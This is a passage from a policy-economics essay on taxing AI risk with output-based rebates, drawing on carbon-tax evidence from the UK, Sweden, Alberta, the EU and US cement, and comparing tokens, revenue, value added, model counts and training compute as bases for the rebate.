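Keeping the work at home improves safety only if most of it would otherwise be done elsewhere. If the full tax drives all 1 million units of output abroad and the developer drops the safety measure there, the result is 1 million units of risk, the same as under the exemption and more than the 600,000 under the rebate. If only half the lost output reappears abroad, at the same risk intensity of 1.0, the full tax leaves 500,000 units of risk, less than the rebate. In this example, the two policies leave equal risk when 60% of the lost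 output reappears abroad. A developer is therefore a poor candidate for a rebate if it would respond to the tax by cancelling a dangerous training run that no one else would carry out. If the government still wants to compensate that developer's owners, a fixed grant does so without paying for more output.

The algebra assumes that safety costs a set amount per unit of output, but a developer may pay for much of its safety work once per model. Testing a model for dangerous abilities costs about the same whether a thousand people use it or a million. Suppose the measure costs a flat $3 million instead of $3 a unit. It still saves $4 of tax per unit, so it pays for itself above 750,000 units. If the full tax reduced home output to 700,000 units, the developer would skip the measure, and a fixed grant wouldn't change that. A rebate that kept output at 1 million units would make the measure worth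 buying. For costs of this kind, a rebate could make AI safer than the tax alone would.

An exemption still makes sense for a developer whose tax would be smaller than the cost of assessing its risk. It requires no output measure or benchmark, and losing the incentive to reduce risk hardly matters when the risk is trivial. It is least suitable for the riskiest developers, who are likely to ask for it most persistently.

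### The UK's discount for energy-intensive plants

The argument so far assumes that firms respond to the tax they would save by cutting a little more. They might not if managers pay more attention to the total bill or if the savings are too small to notice. The UK's Climate Change Levy is a good test because it gave some factories the 80% discount used in the example.

The UK's Climate Change Levy, which began in April 2001, is a tax on the energy that businesses use. It added about 15% to a typical firm's energy bill. A plant that signed a Climate Change Agreement paid a fifth of the rate, which added about 3%, and in return accepted a target for its energy use or carbon emissions. The UK later offered these agreements to data centres too.

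*The impact of a carbon tax on manufacturing* (Martin, de Preux and Wagner, 2014) compared plants paying the full rate with plants paying the discounted rate up to 2004. A simple comparison would be misleading because plants could choose whether to sign up for the discount. Those that signed up were larger, older and more energy-intensive. A plant that already expected to use less energy also had a good reason to join, because its target would be easy to meet.

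The researchers got around this by using the eligibility rules. A plant could get the discount only if it carried out an activity covered by an older pollution law, however much energy it used. For example, a factory making glass containers qualified but one recycling them didn't, although both processes use a lot of energy. The researchers identified eligible plants from a European register of polluting sites and used eligibility as an instrument, meaning they relied only on the differences in tax rate explained by the rules. Plants on and off the register had followed similar trends before 2001.

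Paying the full rate strongly reduced electricity use and energy intensity (the share of revenue spent on energy). The effect was greatest at larger and more energy-intensive plants, the ones governments are most inclined to exempt. The main regressions covered 6,886 plants, but the figures on particular fuels came from a smaller survey. In the year before the levy, only 52 of the 517 plants with electricity data were on the register, so the electricity result depends on a small comparison group.

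The plants with a discount cut less even though they had agreed to targets. Martin, de Preux and Wagner give several reasons to think the targets were too weak to matter:

- By 2002 the participating sectors reported annual savings of 4.5 million tonnes of carbon, when their target for 2010 was only 2.5 million. A slump in steel production explained more than half of this, but other sectors also did much better than their targets required.
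- More than two-thirds of the sectors chose a starting year before 2000, so they could count savings they had made before the agreements existed.
- A plant that missed its target could keep the discount if its sector as a whole succeeded. About 250 sites or groups of sites benefited from this in 2004.

If the targets did force some cuts, the comparison understates what the full tax achieved.

By contrast, an earlier simulation by Ekins and Etheridge (2006) found that the levy and agreements together had cut carbon by more than an undiscounted levy would have, perhaps because negotiating the targets made managers notice cheap savings. That result depends on the official savings being real, which the generous starting years make doubtful, so the comparison of individual plants seems more convincing.

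In principle, a government could attach a better condition to an exemption, such as adopting the $3 measure in the example. The developer's unit cost would rise by $3, its risk intensity would fall to 0.6, and the government would pay nothing. But officials would have to know about the measure in advance. If someone found a $2 measure that cut the risk intensity from 0.6 to 0.3, a developer paying the tax would adopt it to save $3 in tax, with or without a rebate, while an exempt developer would wait until the government rewrote the condition. Since AI safety methods change quickly and developers know more about them than officials do, I expect negotiated conditions to be at least as weak as the UK's targets.

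The study also found no statistically significant effect of the full rate on jobs, revenue or plant closures, though the researchers caution that their test could have missed small losses. A government-commissioned estimate put the revenue lost to the discount at £366 million a year, equal to 44% of what the levy raised in 2003. Energy came to roughly 1.2% of revenue at a typical plant on the full rate, so the gap between a 15% and a 3% tax on energy was worth only about 0.15% of revenue. The tax in the AI example is 10% of unit cost, so the UK result is weak evidence of whether firms would tolerate it.

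### Sweden's cap for the largest emitters

In 1991, Sweden introduced a carbon tax on the fuel that manufacturers burned for heat. It was separate from the electricity tax that Sweden later cut for data centres. To prevent leakage, Sweden capped the total carbon tax that the heaviest emitters had to pay. Firms above the cap still had a large tax bill, but emitting one tonne more or less didn't change it.

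In the AI example, a cap of $5 per unit of output would work the same way. The developer's tax would be $10 without the safety measure and $6 with it, but the cap would reduce both to $5. The developer would therefore skip the measure, even though the government would still collect half the original tax.

*The Effect of Carbon Pricing on Firm Emissions* (Martinsson, Strömberg and colleagues, 2023) tracks Swedish manufacturers from 1990 to 2015. The 10% of firms with the highest emissions faced much lower marginal rates than the rest, sometimes zero, but their total payments cut their operating profit margins by more than 6 percentage points. Their emissions per unit of sales fell only modestly over the 25 years, while the other 90% of firms, which paid more for each extra tonne, cut theirs by much more.

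This comparison proves little on its own, because emissions are harder to cut at a cement kiln than at a furniture factory. So the researchers looked within the highest-emitting tenth of sectors and compared firms that qualified for the exemption in 1991 and 1992 with firms that didn't. Emission intensity fell where the marginal cost of emitting rose, and rose where that cost fell. They found a similar pattern when Sweden brought back a cap in 1997.

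They also estimated the size of the response, using data on about 4,000 firms that produced 85–90% of Swedish manufacturing emissions. A 1% increase in the marginal emissions cost share, their measure of how much a firm pays for emitting a little more, was associated with a fall of about 2% in emissions per unit of sales over three years. An earlier report by two of the researchers, SNS's *Marginal pricing of carbon dioxide emissions leads to climate change adaptation*, estimated a fall of 3.4% for a 1% rise in marginal cost, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

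The response was weaker where cutting emissions was expensive. Firms with high abatement costs and plants that were hard to move, which accounted for 80–90% of emissions, still had an estimated response of 1.7%. Martinsson and colleagues conclude that Sweden could have cut emissions considerably more without the exemptions.

Access to money made a larger difference. The estimated response was below 1% and statistically insignificant among firms that were smaller, younger or privately held. A developer that is short of cash might likewise skip the $3 safety measure even though the measure would save it $4 in tax. A rebate could help if the government paid it when the tax was due, but a developer that waited a year for it would have to borrow in the meantime.

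Neither the UK nor Sweden combined its tax with an output-based rebate, so these studies don't test one directly. But Sweden's largest emitters had a high total bill and little reward for cutting emissions, and they made only modest cuts. A rebate keeps the total bill low while leaving the full reward in place. If firms respond mainly to the reward, as the Swedish results suggest, the rebate should preserve most of the tax's effect on safety.

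### Alberta's levy on data-centre hardware

The Canadian province of Alberta is about to introduce a levy on large data centres. The Government of Alberta's *Bill 12 Financial Statutes Amendment Act (No. 2), 2025* (2025) describes a charge of up to 2% a year on the value of computer equipment in data centres of 75 megawatts or more. Operators can subtract the levy from their provincial corporate income tax. This credit is non-refundable, according to KPMG's *Highlights of the 2026 Alberta Budget* (2026), so the province doesn't pay out any part that exceeds the operator's income tax.

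The levy is due to take effect on 31 December 2026, according to BLG's *Data centre regulation in Alberta*, but Andersen's *Alberta provincial budget tax updates 2026 2027* (2026) gives a start date of 1 January 2026, and Signal49 Research's *Soft Oil Prices Take a Toll on the Books* (2026) gives the 2028–29 fiscal year. The dates may refer to different stages, from the start of the legal provisions to the first revenue.

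If *L* is the levy and *T* is the operator's provincial income tax before the credit, the credit is the smaller of the two. The total bill is therefore:

***L* + *T* − min(*L*, *T*) = max(*L*, *T*)**

The operator pays the larger of the levy and its provincial corporate income tax, so the levy works as a minimum tax. At the full rate, the operator of a data centre with C$5 billion of equipment owes a levy of C$100 million. Alberta's general corporate tax rate is 8%, so the operator needs C$1.25 billion of taxable profit in the province to use the whole credit. The table shows four possible years for this data centre, in millions of Canadian dollars.

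| Taxable profit | Income tax before credit | Levy | Credit used | Total paid | Increase caused by the levy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 500 | 40 | 100 | 40 | 100 | 60 |
| 1,250 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 160 | 100 | 100 | 160 | 0 |

In the last row, if the operator bought another C$500 million of equipment, its levy and its credit would each rise by C$10 million. The levy costs it nothing and gives it no reason to change what it buys.

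The credit also undermines Alberta's effort to get data centres to supply their own electricity by offering them a lower levy. The Government of Alberta's *Implementing Budget 2026* (2026) explains that Bill 17, introduced in March 2026, would base the rate on actual use of public electricity and charge 0% on the rest. Under the formula in the Legislative Assembly of Alberta's *Fiscal Measures Statutes Amendment Act, 2026* (2026), a data centre that took 60% of its power from the grid, all of it at the full rate, would pay 1.2% instead of 1.6%. But the operator in the last row would gain nothing from this, or even from leaving the grid and escaping the levy, because its credit would fall by as much as its levy. The discount only benefits operators with too little income tax to use the full credit.

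The Government of Alberta's consultation document *Levy Administration Technical Discussion* (2025) noted that data centres "pay little corporate taxes in Alberta under the current rules". The province wanted more revenue from them, and a minimum tax is a reasonable way to get it. Taproot Edmonton's *Alberta budget includes data centre levy, cybersecurity spending* (2026) reports that the levy is expected to raise C$102 million when it takes effect in 2028. At the full 2% rate and before any credits, raising that much would require about C$5.1 billion of equipment.

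The levy falls hardest on new data centres, which have bought their chips but haven't yet made a profit. Ryan, a tax consultancy, warned that some sites might never earn enough to use the offset. If Alberta let operators carry unused credits forward, the levy would be closer to a compulsory loan. For an operator that discounts future money at 8% a year, paying C$100 million now and getting it back in five years would cost about C$32 million. BLG reports that the province has signalled that it may allow deferrals and payments in lieu of tax to ease the early years.

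The levy makes the operator of a co-location centre liable. If its tenants own the chips and earn most of the profit, the operator may have too little income tax to use the credit. Todd Coleman, the chief executive of the co-location company eStruxture, expected his clients to have to pay the levy. He told Hemmadi (2025), in *Data centre firms want clarity on Alberta’s ‘surprise’ AI infrastructure levy*, that this could reduce demand for space in Alberta, though his company wasn't changing its plans.

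A tax on AI risk with the same credit would work badly. Suppose the developer in the earlier example produces 1 million units, so it owes $10 million in risk tax without the safety measure and $6 million with it. If it also owes $20 million in corporate income tax, its total bill is $20 million either way, apart from a small deduction for the cost of the measure, so it has no reason to spend $3 million on safety. A developer that owes no income tax would save $4 million by adopting the measure, but it would get no relief, so it would have the same reason to move abroad as under the full tax.

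Letting developers deduct the risk tax from their taxable profit would do much less damage. At an 8% income-tax rate, a deduction returns 8 cents of each dollar of risk tax, while a full credit returns the whole dollar. The safety measure is also a deductible business expense. The $4 saving therefore falls to $3.68 and the $3 cost to $2.76, so a profitable developer still buys the measure.

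## Setting the size of the rebate

The size of a rebate with a fixed benchmark affects how much AI work the developer does at home, but not the reward for safety. If the rebate is too small, work leaves for countries without the tax, and if it is too large, the government pays for dangerous work that nobody would otherwise have done.

### The foreign harm that one unit prevents

Suppose a developer produces one more unit at home and foreign developers respond by producing λ fewer, where λ is the replacement rate. World output rises by 1 − λ units, each worth the market price *p* to customers. The home developer spends *c*(*r*) on the extra unit. Foreign developers save λ*p*, because under competition the last unit costs about as much to make as it sells for. Before counting any harm, the world gains *p* − *c*(*r*).

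Now let *D* be the expected harm from one unit of risk and *r_f* the foreign developers' risk intensity. The extra unit adds *Dr* of harm at home and prevents *D*λ*r_f* abroad, so its net value to the world is:

**p − c(r) − Dr + Dλr_f**

The developer's own profit on the unit, after tax and rebate, is:

**p − c(r) − τr + b**

If the tax equals the harm (τ = *D*), the two expressions match when:

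**b∗ = D × λ × r_f**

The best rebate per unit equals the foreign harm that the unit prevents. With this rebate, the developer stops expanding when another unit would no longer benefit the world.

In the example from the previous section, the tax is $10 per unit of risk. Suppose this equals the harm, λ is 0.4, and foreign work carries 1.2 units of risk per unit of output. The rebate should then be 10 × 0.4 × 1.2 = $4.80 per unit of output. A developer that has adopted the $3 safety measure owes $6 in tax per unit of output, so it pays $1.20 after the rebate. Refunding the whole $6 would require a λ of at least 0.5, and the $8 rebate used earlier would require about 0.67.

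The rebate can exceed the tax if the home developer is much safer than its rivals. At a risk intensity of 0.4, the developer would owe $4 in tax and receive a $4.80 rebate. This is reasonable, because each unit it makes prevents more harm abroad than it causes at home.

The formula depends on several assumptions, and some are easy to relax:

- The tax covers the full harm. If it were only $8 per unit of risk, the home developer would already escape $1.20 of the harm it causes, and the rebate should fall to $3.60.
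- Foreign developers pay nothing for their risk. If their government charged $5 per unit of risk, only the other $5 would be uncompensated, and the rebate should be $2.40.
- The home government cares about harm equally wherever the work happens.
- Markets are competitive, and the rebate has no side effects on other taxes or on export prices.
- Harm grows in proportion to output. This is the least safe assumption for AI.

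The replacement rate, λ, also has to count both the work that moves abroad with its developer and the work that foreign rivals take over. If a quarter of the lost work moves and rivals replace a fifth of the rest, λ is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.4. A rebate based on this average may be too small to keep the developers that can move. With a $4.80 rebate, the developer in the earlier example would earn only 80 cents a unit at home but $2 abroad, so it would leave unless the rebate rose to $6. For that developer λ is 1, and its foreign risk intensity would be 1.0 because it would drop the safety measure abroad. The formula then gives a maximum rebate of $10, so the $6 is worth paying if officials can tell that the threat to leave is real.

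### Two numbers that nobody has measured

Nobody has observed a replacement rate for AI risk. The evidence on data centres and electricity taxes is about where computing goes, and is little help in predicting whether a foreign developer would train a similar model after a domestic one gave up.

Chips make the question harder. If the world's supply is fixed for a year or two, every chip a domestic developer stops using is available to someone else, which would put the replacement rate for computing near one. But the new user might be running a weather model, and then the replacement rate for risk could be close to zero. Export controls might also keep the chip in the country.

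Foreign risk intensity is no easier to estimate. The formula uses the risk intensity of whichever developer takes over the lost work, which could differ a lot from the foreign average. A foreign laboratory might have weaker safeguards but also a less capable model, so even the direction of the difference is unclear. The table shows how much the best rebate varies over ranges that seem hard to rule out, with harm still at $10 per unit of risk.

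| Replacement rate | Foreign risk intensity 0.6 | Foreign risk intensity 1.2 | Foreign risk intensity 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $1.20 | $2.40 | $4.80 |
| 0.4 | $2.40 | $4.80 | $9.60 |
| 0.8 | $4.80 | $9.60 | $19.20 |

Multiplying two averages can also give the wrong answer. Suppose it is equally likely that λ is 0.2 and foreign risk intensity is 0.8, or that λ is 0.6 and foreign risk intensity is 1.6. The averages are still 0.4 and 1.2, but the expected foreign harm is $5.60, because the work most likely to reappear abroad goes to less careful developers. In that case, the $4.80 rebate is too low.

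Small errors in the rebate cause little loss. Suppose each extra dollar of rebate raises home output by 50,000 units and the right rebate is $4.80. A rebate of $8 then produces 160,000 units too many. The net damage rises from almost nothing on the first of these units to $3.20 on the last, for a total loss of about $256,000. With no rebate, 240,000 worthwhile units are lost, each with an average net benefit of $2.40, for a total loss of $576,000. When output responds linearly, as here, any rebate less than twice the right amount is better than none. A full $6 refund would do more damage than no rebate only if the right figure were below $3, which at a foreign risk intensity of 1.2 means a replacement rate below 0.25.

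An excessive rebate costs the treasury much more than it costs the world. An extra $3.20 per unit on 1 million units costs the government $3.2 million, most of which is a gift to the developer. The developer then has a reason to lobby to keep the higher rebate. The effects of too small a rebate can be just as hard to reverse, since a developer that has built a data centre abroad won't return when the government raises the rebate by a dollar. I would start near the middle of the plausible range rather than default to a full refund.

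### How large the rebate is in carbon models

Carbon economists reach similar conclusions with more elaborate models. *Is there a rationale for output-based rebating of environmental levies?* (Bernard, Fischer and Fox, 2007) found that the best rebate is higher in industries whose customers switch easily to untaxed producers, and that a full rebate can cost more than none even where a partial one is worthwhile. Böhringer, Bye and colleagues (2014) describe that paper as the standard reference in *Output-based rebating of carbon taxes in the neighbor’s backyard*.

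The best rebate varied widely in an earlier model. Bernard, Fischer and Vielle (2001), in *Is There a Rationale for Rebating Environmental Levies?*, simulated an economy with one industry that pays a pollution tax and another that the government can't tax. They varied how readily consumers substitute one industry's goods for the other's, or for leisure. In one version of the model, the best rebate was 125% to 149% of the tax when the two goods were fairly close substitutes, and 12% to 28% when they weren't. In another version, it fell slightly below zero for goods that people use together, meaning that the taxed industry should pay an extra charge. No rebate is justified if the untaxed industry doesn't pollute, or if the government can put a suitable tax on that industry's output.

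Böhringer and colleagues applied the idea to Canada, with the United States as its large neighbour. They used a model of the world economy to find the rebate that maximises Canadian welfare, including the value Canada places on reducing global emissions. A US carbon tax reduced the best Canadian rebate only very slightly. The best rebate was extremely sensitive to the Armington elasticity, which measures how readily buyers switch between domestic and foreign versions of a product. However, missing the best rate reduced welfare only slightly, which fits the arithmetic above.

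The rebates calculated to return each industry to its pre-tax output differed widely between industries. A government could easily confuse the aim of restoring output with that of preventing harm abroad. A developer will naturally ask for a rebate large enough to restore its sales, but the formula bases the rebate only on the harm it prevents abroad, and a developer can lose many sales without causing much harm there.

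### Charging foreign developers instead

A border charge is usually the carbon price times the emissions in an imported product, and a full border adjustment also refunds the charge on exports. Fischer and Fox (2012), in *Comparing policies to combat emissions leakage*, simulated these options and an output rebate for energy-intensive industries in the United States, Canada and Europe. Full border adjustment usually reduced global emissions the most, though rebates to key manufacturers achieved many of the gains. None of the policies was certain to reduce global emissions, because bringing production home also raises domestic emissions.

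Monjon and Quirion give more detailed results for Europe in *Addressing leakage in the EU ETS*. They modelled cement, aluminium, steel and electricity in 2016, with emissions capped at 85% of their 2005 level and no climate policy elsewhere. They ran the model with low and high Armington elasticities. The leakage ratio in the table is the rise in foreign emissions divided by the fall in European emissions.

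| Policy | Carbon price per tonne | Leakage ratio, all four sectors | Leakage ratio, steel (low elasticities) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction all allowances | €24 | 4.5% to 11.4% | 9% |
| Free allowances in proportion to output, all sectors | €48 | About 1% to 2% | Near zero |
| Auction with full border adjustment | Slightly above €24 | Negative | −12% |

A negative ratio means that foreign emissions fell too. Europeans bought less steel under the border adjustment, so foreign mills made less for them. Those mills also paid a higher charge than European mills because they emitted 1.73 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, compared with 1.26 in Europe. With free allowances, European production fell less, but customers had little reason to use less steel.

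The carbon price doubled for the same reason. When customers don't cut back, producers must reduce emissions per tonne of output further to stay under the cap. A tax on AI risk has a fixed rate and no cap, so if customers didn't cut back, total risk would be higher instead.

The waste is clearest in electricity, because Europe barely trades it with the rest of the world. When power companies received free allowances, lower production accounted for only 6% of their emission cuts, compared with 35% to 38% under the other policies. Fischer and Fox therefore advise against rebates for energy producers in the 2009 version of their paper. Likewise, AI services that foreign developers can't supply for legal or security reasons shouldn't earn a rebate.

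These comparisons favour border adjustment, but it would be difficult to apply to AI. A foreign model answers requests over the internet, so there is no shipment for customs officers to weigh, as there is with steel. The home government would also have to assess the risk of each foreign model, and the developer might refuse to cooperate. Setting a rebate requires only a rough estimate of foreign risk and no foreign inspections.

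### Adding a tax on use

Instead of a border charge and export refund, a government can use an output rebate and a consumption tax, all set at the same size. Böhringer, Rosendahl and Storrøsten (2015) proved in *Mitigating Carbon Leakage* that the two policies are equivalent. The consumption tax applies to all domestic purchases, including those by businesses, whether a domestic or a foreign company made the product.

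In the AI example, the government would pay its $4.80 rebate and add a $4.80 charge to each unit that home customers use. The table shows the net charge per unit, assuming the home developer has adopted the safety measure.

| Developer and customer | Rebate alone | Rebate with consumption tax |
|---|---|---|
| Home developer, home customer | $1.20 | $6.00 |
| Home developer, foreign customer | $1.20 | $1.20 |
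| Foreign developer, home customer | $0 | $4.80 |
| Foreign developer, foreign customer | $0 | $0 |

The home developer's disadvantage is $1.20 in both markets, with or without the consumption tax. The consumption tax changes the price that home customers pay. With the rebate alone, that price includes almost none of the cost of the risk, but adding the consumption tax makes it include all $6 of the home developer's tax, which gives customers a reason to use less.

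Böhringer and colleagues tested the rebate with a consumption tax in a simplified world of two identical regions, one of which cut its emissions by 20%. Used alone, the rebate improved that region's welfare when domestic and foreign goods were close substitutes, but reduced it when they were less close (an Armington elasticity of 1 or 2). It raised the global cost of the policy at every elasticity they tried. Adding the consumption tax lowered that cost each time, and global cost was lowest when the tax was about equal to the rebate. But the other region lost and would presumably object. The model omits leakage through fuel prices, so its leakage rates are lower than most.

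Combining the rebate with a consumption tax is useful for AI mainly because nobody knows the replacement rate. If the rate turns out to be zero, the rebate was a mistake, but the consumption tax cancels it at home, so the full $6 still discourages domestic use and only exports remain subsidised.

The tax would do less to reduce the danger of foreign training. A foreign developer would owe $4.80 per unit however carefully it trained its model, so the tax would give it no reason to train more carefully. If the home country accounted for a tenth of that developer's sales, the tax would not apply to the other nine-tenths. It also would not cover a model that anyone can download free and run privately, or one that its developer trains but never sells.

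### Cement and the problem of few competitors

So far the price of AI work has been close to its cost, but an industry with few firms may hold back output to keep prices high. A tax would then cut production that was already too low. *Output-Based Allocation of Environmental Policy Revenues and Imperfect Competition* (Fischer, 2002) lists this as one argument for an output subsidy and the shift of production to exempt firms as another.

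The formula needs one more term. When a large firm sells another unit, the price falls slightly on everything else it sells. Let *m* be that lost revenue per extra unit. The firm counts it as a cost, but its customers gain the same amount, so the best rebate becomes:

**b∗ = D × λ × r_f + m**

If *m* were $2, the rebate in the AI example would rise from $4.80 to $6.80.

US cement makers have few domestic competitors, but those near the coast also compete with imports. *Market-Based Emissions Regulation and Industry Dynamics* (Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan, 2016) models how these companies would respond to a carbon price. In the model, they compete in separate regional markets and decide each year how much to produce, whether to expand and whether to close.

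Microeconomic Insights' *Can market based regulation reduce greenhouse gas emissions?*, a summary of the study, reports a net loss of $18 billion from auctioning permits when each tonne of carbon does $30 of damage and the permit price equals that damage. Plants closed, the survivors gained market power, and equally polluting imports replaced much of the lost cement. Free permits based on past production slowed the closures but gave companies no reason to produce more, and they reduced welfare when the damage was below $60 a tonne. Permits in proportion to current output did substantially better, improving welfare once the damage exceeded $40 a tonne. When the damage was high, a border charge did better still.

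The study also estimated the best carbon tax if the government could choose any rate. With damage of $45 a tonne, the best tax was only $15 in inland markets, where imports hardly compete, and $5 on the coast. Adding a border charge raised the best coastal tax to $25. Leakage therefore explains about $20 of the $40 gap between the damage and the best tax on the coast, and market power explains most of the rest.

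For cement, lowering the tax and paying a rebate have similar effects, because emissions in the model closely follow production. The effects would differ for AI developers, who can change how much risk they create per unit of output.

The closures matter more than the immediate fall in output. An earlier version by Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan (2013) compared the full model with one in which plants could produce less but not close or shrink. At a carbon price of $21, auctioning caused a negligible loss when plants could not close or shrink, and a loss of more than $1 billion when they could. A test based only on the first year of an AI tax could miss most of its effect in the same way.

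It is less clear whether leading AI developers restrict output. Few firms can train the most capable models, which suggests market power. But unlike the cement makers, a developer that sells below cost to win users is expanding output, so *m* could be zero or negative. A government should have evidence of restricted output before adding anything to the rebate. It should also consider that refunds based on market share can weaken a large firm's incentive to cut emissions, as *Market Power and Output-Based Refunding of Environmental Policy Revenues* (Fischer 2003) shows.

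### When the harm comes from getting there first

A second steel mill does about as much damage to the climate as the first, but the harm from AI may not add up in this way. The first model that can design a dangerous pathogen creates a new threat, while the tenth model with the same ability may add little to it. If most of the harm comes from the first model to gain a dangerous ability, or from AI advancing faster than safety research and public defences, output is the wrong basis for a rebate.

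The rebate could then make matters worse. At $4.80 a unit, a developer selling 100 million units a year would receive $480 million, which it could spend on training its next model sooner. The rebate also increases the prize for winning the race, because the winner expects to sell more units and collect a rebate on each. That prize may already be too large for the world's good, since part of it is business taken from rivals, so a tax on AI risk should shrink it.

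The closer a foreign developer is behind the domestic leader, the stronger the objection that slowing the leader achieves nothing because the foreign developer will build the same dangerous ability anyway. Suppose a tax without a rebate delays the domestic leader by six months. If the nearest foreign rival is 18 months behind, the world gets the ability six months later. If the rival is only two months behind, the world gets it two months later, and the rival has it first.

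Suppose also that each month of delay prevents $1 billion of expected harm, because defences improve in the meantime, and that the less careful foreign developer arriving first adds $3 billion. The tax prevents $6 billion of harm in the first situation. In the second it prevents $2 billion and adds $3 billion, for a net loss of $1 billion. The two effects balance when the leader is three months ahead, so a rebate that restored the leader's original pace would reduce expected harm if the lead were shorter than that and increase it if the lead were longer.

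This treats the foreign rival's progress as independent of the leader's, which is doubtful. Followers learn from the leader's published methods, hire its staff and train on its models' answers. If they depend heavily on these sources, slowing the leader slows them too. The replacement rate is then negative, as it is for goods used together in the model by Bernard and colleagues, and the formula gives a charge instead of a rebate. At a rate of −0.2, the developer would owe an extra $2.40 per unit.

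The reply is strongest when the leading developer can move the training run abroad. If it does, the date of arrival hardly changes, but the home country can no longer supervise the work. This justifies paying the developer to stay, but not paying it more for growing faster. A fixed grant that requires it to keep all its most advanced training under home supervision would give it a reason to stay with less encouragement to speed up.

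Much of the harm from AI still grows with use, because each additional user might misuse a model and each additional copy might fail. If $6 of the $10 tax covers this kind of harm and $4 covers earlier arrival, the formula applies only to the $6, and the rebate falls from $4.80 to $2.88.

I would pay no output rebate for training that would go well beyond the best existing model unless there were good evidence that a foreign rival was close behind and less careful. Only a few developers can attempt such training, so a government could also require a permit for each run. A tax is most useful when there are too many firms for officials to examine one by one.

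## Choosing the output that earns the rebate

The rebate in the earlier example was $4.80 per unit of output, and a government can't pay it until the law defines a unit. Steel output can be measured in tonnes, but there is no agreed unit for AI. A law could count the tokens that a developer's models generate, the developer's revenue or value added, the computing it uses for training in its home country, or the number of models it releases.

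The output that earns the rebate has to fall when a developer moves its training abroad, or the rebate gives the developer no reason to stay. It shouldn't fall when the developer reduces risk, because the lost rebate would cancel some of the tax saving. Faking a unit of output should also cost more than the rebate for that unit. No government appears to have tried any of these measures in a rebate for AI, so the comparison rests on reasoning and invented figures.

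### Sales at home and training abroad

The developer in the relocation test owed $360 million a year in tax on its training. Suppose it could avoid that tax by training abroad, at an extra cost of $100 million a year. Suppose also that the government offers a rebate of $288 million, or 80% of the tax, and pays it on sales to domestic customers. The table shows what the developer pays each year for the tax and the move, less the rebate, in millions of dollars.

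| | Train at home | Train abroad |
|---|---|---|
| No rebate | 360 | 100 |
| Rebate on domestic sales | 72 | −188 |
| Rebate on domestic training | 72 | 100 |

The developer receives the sales rebate wherever it trains, so training abroad saves it $260 million with or without the rebate. The government spends $288 million, and the developer still moves its training abroad. With a rebate on domestic training instead, staying is $28 million cheaper than leaving.

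If the rebate counted only tokens generated on domestic servers, the developer would have a reason to keep its servers in the country, but not its training. A trained model is a file that the developer can copy from a foreign training site to a domestic data centre.

The law could require that the model be trained at home, but a developer might do the first 95% of the computing abroad and the last 5% at home. It would be fair to pay 5% of the full rebate for that model. But officials would have to measure training compute to calculate that share, and they could then base the rebate directly on training compute.

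### Tokens and falling prices

A fixed rebate per token also becomes a larger share of the price as prices fall. Suppose a developer charges $10 per million tokens and the government sets the rebate at 50 cents per million, or 5% of the price. If the price falls fiftyfold, to 20 cents, the same rebate is 250% of the price.

The developer then doesn't need customers. It can have its models write text that nobody reads, at a cost of perhaps 20 cents per million tokens, and collect a 50-cent rebate on each million. This is profitable whenever a million tokens cost less than 50 cents to generate.

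Even if nobody cheats, a fall in token prices could leave the government paying a rebate larger than the developer's sales. At the old price, a developer with $1 billion of sales generated 100 trillion tokens and received a $50 million rebate. If customers respond to the lower price by using fifty times as many tokens, its sales are still $1 billion but its rebate is $2.5 billion.

A fiftyfold fall in price would be absurd for steel but is conceivable for AI. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) reports that Google has reduced its emissions per prompt more than thirtyfold. Emissions aren't prices, but the reduction shows how fast the resources needed for a unit of AI output can shrink.

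Officials could limit the damage by resetting the rebate often. If the price fell fiftyfold over three years at a steady rate, a rebate reset to 5% of the price every January would reach about 18% of the price by the end of December. Resetting it every quarter would keep it below 7%.

Tokens also differ from tonnes in that companies split text into them differently, which resetting can't fix. A rebate per token would favour the same inefficient models that a token tax penalises.

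### Revenue and value added

A rebate set at 5% of revenue stays at 5% when prices fall, and officials can check the revenue against the company's accounts. It also works for services that don't bill by the token. But developers could inflate their revenue with circular sales. If two developers each bought $100 million of AI services from the other, the payments would cancel out, but together they would report $200 million of extra revenue and collect $10 million in rebates.

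Ordinary resale has a similar effect. A developer sells access to its model for $100 to a software company, which builds it into a product that sells for $150. If both companies qualify, the government pays a rebate on $250 of revenue for a product worth $150.

Value added avoids both problems because each company subtracts what it buys from others. The two developers' circular purchases cancel out. The developer that sells to the software company has $100 of value added and the software company has $50, assuming they buy nothing else.

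Value added is a poor measure of where training happens. The developer in the relocation test has the same value added whether the computers it rents are at home or abroad. If the developer owned its data centres and moved them to a foreign subsidiary, its domestic value added would fall, but it could offset some of the fall by booking more profit at home.

A young developer might also have no value added on which to claim a rebate. If it sells $1 billion of services and spends $1.5 billion on rented computing, its value added is −$500 million. It would get no rebate while it was spending heavily on training and still deciding where to train.

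### Models released

The number of models depends on how the developer packages its work, so counting them is less simple than it looks. If the rebate were $10 million per model, a developer could release 20 slightly altered versions of one model, at a cost of perhaps $100,000 each, and collect $200 million for $2 million of work.

Officials could weight each model by the compute used to train it, which would turn the measure into training compute. The unweighted count would also reward releasing models, which was the dangerous act in the first example of a tax on AI risk. A developer that trained a model and decided it was too risky to release would lose the rebate.

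### Training compute

Domestic training compute, measured in FLOPs, is the only one of the five measures that falls automatically when training moves abroad. But it is useless under a tax on compute, because the rebate would only lower the tax rate. If a developer pays $10 in tax on each unit of compute and gets $8 back on the same unit, it faces a tax of $2, as it would with an 80% discount. A full rebate would be an exemption. No developer could do better than the benchmark either, because every developer uses one unit of compute per unit of compute.

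A rebate on compute works better alongside a tax on measured risk. Suppose the tax is $1 million per unit of risk and the rebate is $800,000 per unit of compute. A training run uses 100 units of compute and creates 100 units of risk. The developer owes $100 million and receives $80 million. If it adds safeguards that reduce the risk to 60 units, its tax falls by $40 million and its rebate stays the same, so it keeps the whole saving.

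The developer could also remove 40 units of risk by shrinking the run to 60 units of compute. Its tax would again fall by $40 million, but its rebate would fall by $32 million, so it would save only $8 million. The rebate therefore preserves the reward for making each unit of compute safer but removes most of the reward for using less compute. This is a serious flaw if much of the danger comes from scale.

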